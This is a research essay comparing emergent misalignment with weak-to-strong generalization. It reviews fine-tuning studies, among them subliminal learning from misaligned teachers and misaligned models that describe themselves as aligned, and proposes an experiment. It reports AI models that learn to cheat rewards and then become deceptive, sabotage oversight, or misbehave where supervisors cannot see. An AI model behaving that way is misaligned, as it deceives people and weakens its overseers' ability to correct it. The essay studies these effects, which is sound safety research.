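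Misaligned models also don't always describe themselves as misaligned. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on six narrow harmful datasets. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while others produced harmful output but identified as aligned AI systems. The second group doesn't rule out an adopted malicious motive, because a malicious character might lie about itself, but it does make a model's self-description poor evidence that it has adopted one.

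### Habits that spread without an author

Broad changes can also occur when the data contains nothing that resembles a motive. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences of symbols. Each task had two valid kinds of answer, such as repeating the last or the first step of a sequence. They called one kind "aligned" and the other "misaligned", although neither was better.

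The researchers first trained the model to give aligned answers in every domain (the equivalent of a topic), then misaligned answers in just one. The misaligned answers spread to other domains, and spread further for tasks the model had learned well. The researchers suggest that a model performs well-learned tasks using computations that many domains share, so changing the task in one domain changes it in others. The finding rests on only six tasks, and the trend was weaker after they accounted for how much each task had changed in the training domain.

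This suggests a shared capacity that doesn't involve intent. Larger models may have better representations of which examples belong together. Lang and colleagues argue that this helps a student override a wrong label when most similar examples have the right one. If the answers are all bad, the same grouping will spread the bad behavior. The same tendency could therefore improve accuracy in one case and cause misalignment in the other, which would answer the objection about opposite responses.

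This can't be the whole explanation, though. If the majority of labels always determined the direction, a dataset with 75% good health advice shouldn't have caused any misalignment. Askin and colleagues also used a model far too small to represent authors, so their finding shows that habits can spread without inference of motive, but not that they do so in large models.

A model can become misaligned even when its training data has no visible flaw to recognize. Askin and colleagues trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on harmless-looking text from misaligned teachers, after filtering out misaligned answers. The teachers had an average misalignment rate of 83%, and the students reached 58%, compared with 7% for the original model. This effect, called subliminal learning, may work differently from emergent misalignment. The students and teachers in these experiments also started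 as the same model, unlike those in weak-to-strong training.

### When each effect appears

In weak-to-strong training, students generalize first and copy their teacher's errors later, at least when the student is much more capable than the teacher. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) offers a possible reason, based on a simplified network. The student outperforms its teacher by combining a difficult skill it has already learned, which is useful for many tasks, with an easier, more specialized skill it learns from the teacher. But too much training on the teacher's data can make the student forget the difficult skill.

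Models trained on insecure code usually learn to write it before they become broadly misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints of each model during training and looked for the last one at which the model trained on insecure code was not significantly less aligned than the one trained on secure code. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, models had learned an average of 93% of the narrow task by that checkpoint, with a range of 75% to 100%. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached it after about 1,000 examples, or 8 of 40 training steps.

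If a model infers that the author is malicious and writes insecure code because a malicious character would, broad misalignment should appear with the habit of writing insecure code or before it. Schreiber and Goldstein call this pattern "Generalize-First". An ideal reasoner like the one in the medical textbook example would also need far fewer than 1,000 cases of sabotage to become suspicious. Fine-tuning changes a model gradually, so the model may not react as quickly as an ideal reasoner, but that doesn't explain why the insecure code comes first. The late onset of misalignment better fits Schreiber and Goldstein's explanation that it comes from continuing to train after the model has learned the task.

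Reckless medical advice caused misalignment much earlier, at 38.6% of training progress on average. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 93% for code, because it measures how far the training loss had fallen, while the 93% measures skill at the task. A rough comparison is possible in training steps, where the last safe point came between steps 1 and 4 for medical advice and between steps 8 and 36 for code. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had no safe point on the medical data.

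The results on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, favor Schreiber and Goldstein's explanation that the medical data is closer to their test questions. One could also argue that models infer the motive behind bad medical advice sooner because the harm is easier to see. But among the medical models that became less truthful, the last safe point came at 88% of loss progress on average. If the models had inferred a deceptive author early on, their truthfulness should probably have dropped early too.

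However, both patterns can occur with the same data. When training on insecure code reduced truthfulness, it usually did so after the model had learned nearly all of the task, but in two of the 13 runs, truthfulness fell when the model had learned less than 6% of it.

Misalignment may also develop before standard tests reveal it. Schreiber and Goldstein stopped training two models at their safe points, then gave them system prompts designed to bring out bad behavior. Under several of these prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained version and 21% to 27% for the version trained on secure code. Qwen had apparently learned much of the misalignment before it showed up under normal conditions. The evidence was weaker for DeepSeek-V3.1. When told to be evil, its early-stopped version gave misaligned answers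 45% of the time, closer to the secure-code version (36%) than to the fully trained one (74%).

The timing therefore doesn't settle whether models infer a motive. The shared-capacity claim links emergent misalignment to the early stage of weak-to-strong training, when students outperform their supervisors, but the timing suggests that it more closely resembles the later stage, when students start to copy their supervisors' errors. In both cases, the harm tends to increase with further training on flawed data, and stopping early can limit it. If these two harms did share a cause, that wouldn't explain the gain from weak labels. It also wouldn't clearly predict that larger models are more vulnerable, since larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors.

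### Accuracy and conduct

Weak-to-strong generalization also concerns accuracy on the trained task, while emergent misalignment concerns behavior outside it. A student could correct most of its supervisor's medical mistakes and still give worse answers about crime or politics, and PGR would not reveal the problem.

Wang and colleagues connect the two effects by listing weak supervision as a practical route to misalignment. If supervisors can't detect cheating in some area, a model may learn to cheat for high rewards and then misbehave elsewhere. In an early test, models that had learned to cheat on coding problems showed no broad misalignment on the main measure, but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) found that when strong students under weak supervision have conflicting goals, some of the resulting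 misbehavior occurs in areas the students know about and their supervisors don't. This problem grew as the capability gap widened.

These findings suggest that weak supervision can fail to prevent bad conduct, but they don't show that the ability to outperform a weak supervisor causes that conduct.

### What the competing accounts predict

Three accounts remain plausible. One ability to infer intent might produce both effects. The effects might instead share only a reliance on knowledge and good representations, without any inference about the labels' authors. Or they might have separate causes: the weak-to-strong gain might arise because the supervisor's errors are hard to learn, and the misalignment because the model continues training on data that resembles the test.

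| Test | One ability to infer intent | Shared knowledge only | Separate causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate-looking and honest-looking flaws, equally easy to recognize | Deliberate-looking flaws cause more misalignment | Little difference | Depends on how closely each dataset resembles the test |
| A note that explains who made the labels and why | Changes both PGR and misalignment | May reduce misalignment by making flaws expected, with little effect on PGR | May change either one alone |
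| Larger models from the same family | Both effects grow, even after adjusting for recognition | Both grow, but only as far as recognition improves | No fixed relation |
| Order during training | Broad misalignment comes with the narrow habit or before it | No firm prediction | Broad misalignment usually comes later |

Work on inoculation prompts partly covers the second test, since explaining bad data can reduce misalignment. But nobody appears to have checked whether a similar explanation would change PGR. The third test requires measuring both effects in the same models, and the existing size comparisons measured only one of them.

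### An experiment that could decide

No published study appears to combine all the necessary measurements. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues come closest, because they varied how wrong the answers were, measured the model's beliefs before and after training, and tested for broad misalignment. They also repeated the main experiment on models with 7 and 31 billion parameters, but these came from different families, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. All their flawed datasets contained answers that a model had deliberately made wrong, so none of the errors came from a lack of ability. The study also doesn't report PGR.

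*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) varied the proportion of wrong answers in coding, finance, health and law, using both obvious and subtle errors, and measured both task performance and misalignment. Burns and colleagues kept the error rate fixed and changed which labels were wrong, but measured only accuracy. A decisive experiment would combine these designs.

1. **Choose the models.** Take at least five sizes from one family, with the same architecture and similar pretraining. The Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters would be suitable.
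2. **Make three flawed datasets.** Use the same medical questions in each, with short written answers, and make 25% of the answers wrong. In the first dataset, the errors fall at random. In the second, they are the genuine mistakes of a small model. In the third, they fall where a wrong answer would do a patient the most harm, so that they look deliberate.
3. **Measure recognition before training.** Check how strongly each model prefers the right answers to the wrong ones, and whether it can tell which errors look deliberate.
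4. **Fine-tune and save checkpoints.** Train every model on each dataset with several random seeds, and train another copy on correct answers. That copy provides both the strong ceiling and a control for the effects of ordinary fine-tuning.
5. **Measure both effects.** At each checkpoint, calculate PGR on new medical questions and the rate of misaligned answers to questions unrelated to medicine.

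All three datasets would be 75% accurate, so every PGR would be calculated from the same supervisor score. Bad health advice also caused mild misalignment in GPT-4o at this 25% error rate. The effect might be smaller in these models, so the researchers would need many test questions to detect it.

The deliberate-looking errors would also follow a simple pattern, which a student could learn more easily, and would be more dangerous than the others. To control for the pattern, a fourth dataset could confine its errors to one harmless subject, such as the names of bones. To control for the danger, the researchers could use the dangerous errors twice, with notes in the training prompts attributing them to a confused trainee in one version and to someone who wanted to injure patients in the other. The answers would be identical, so any difference in the results would come from the notes. Testing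 the models with and without the notes would help show whether a note had changed what the model learned or only where it misbehaved.

The shared-capacity claim would have strong support if larger models discounted the trainee's errors but became broadly misaligned after training on the saboteur's, and if this difference grew with size among models that recognized the errors equally well. Shared knowledge would be a better explanation if it made no difference whom the errors were attributed to, or if the trend with size disappeared after adjusting for how well the models recognized the errors.

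Even a positive result would leave some doubt, because many abilities grow with model size and would correlate with both effects. To separate this ability from size, researchers could train one copy of a model to distinguish honest mistakes from sabotage, and a second copy to identify the same mistakes without considering why anyone made them. If inferring intent drives both effects, the first copy should both discount honest mistakes better than the second and become more misaligned after training on sabotage.
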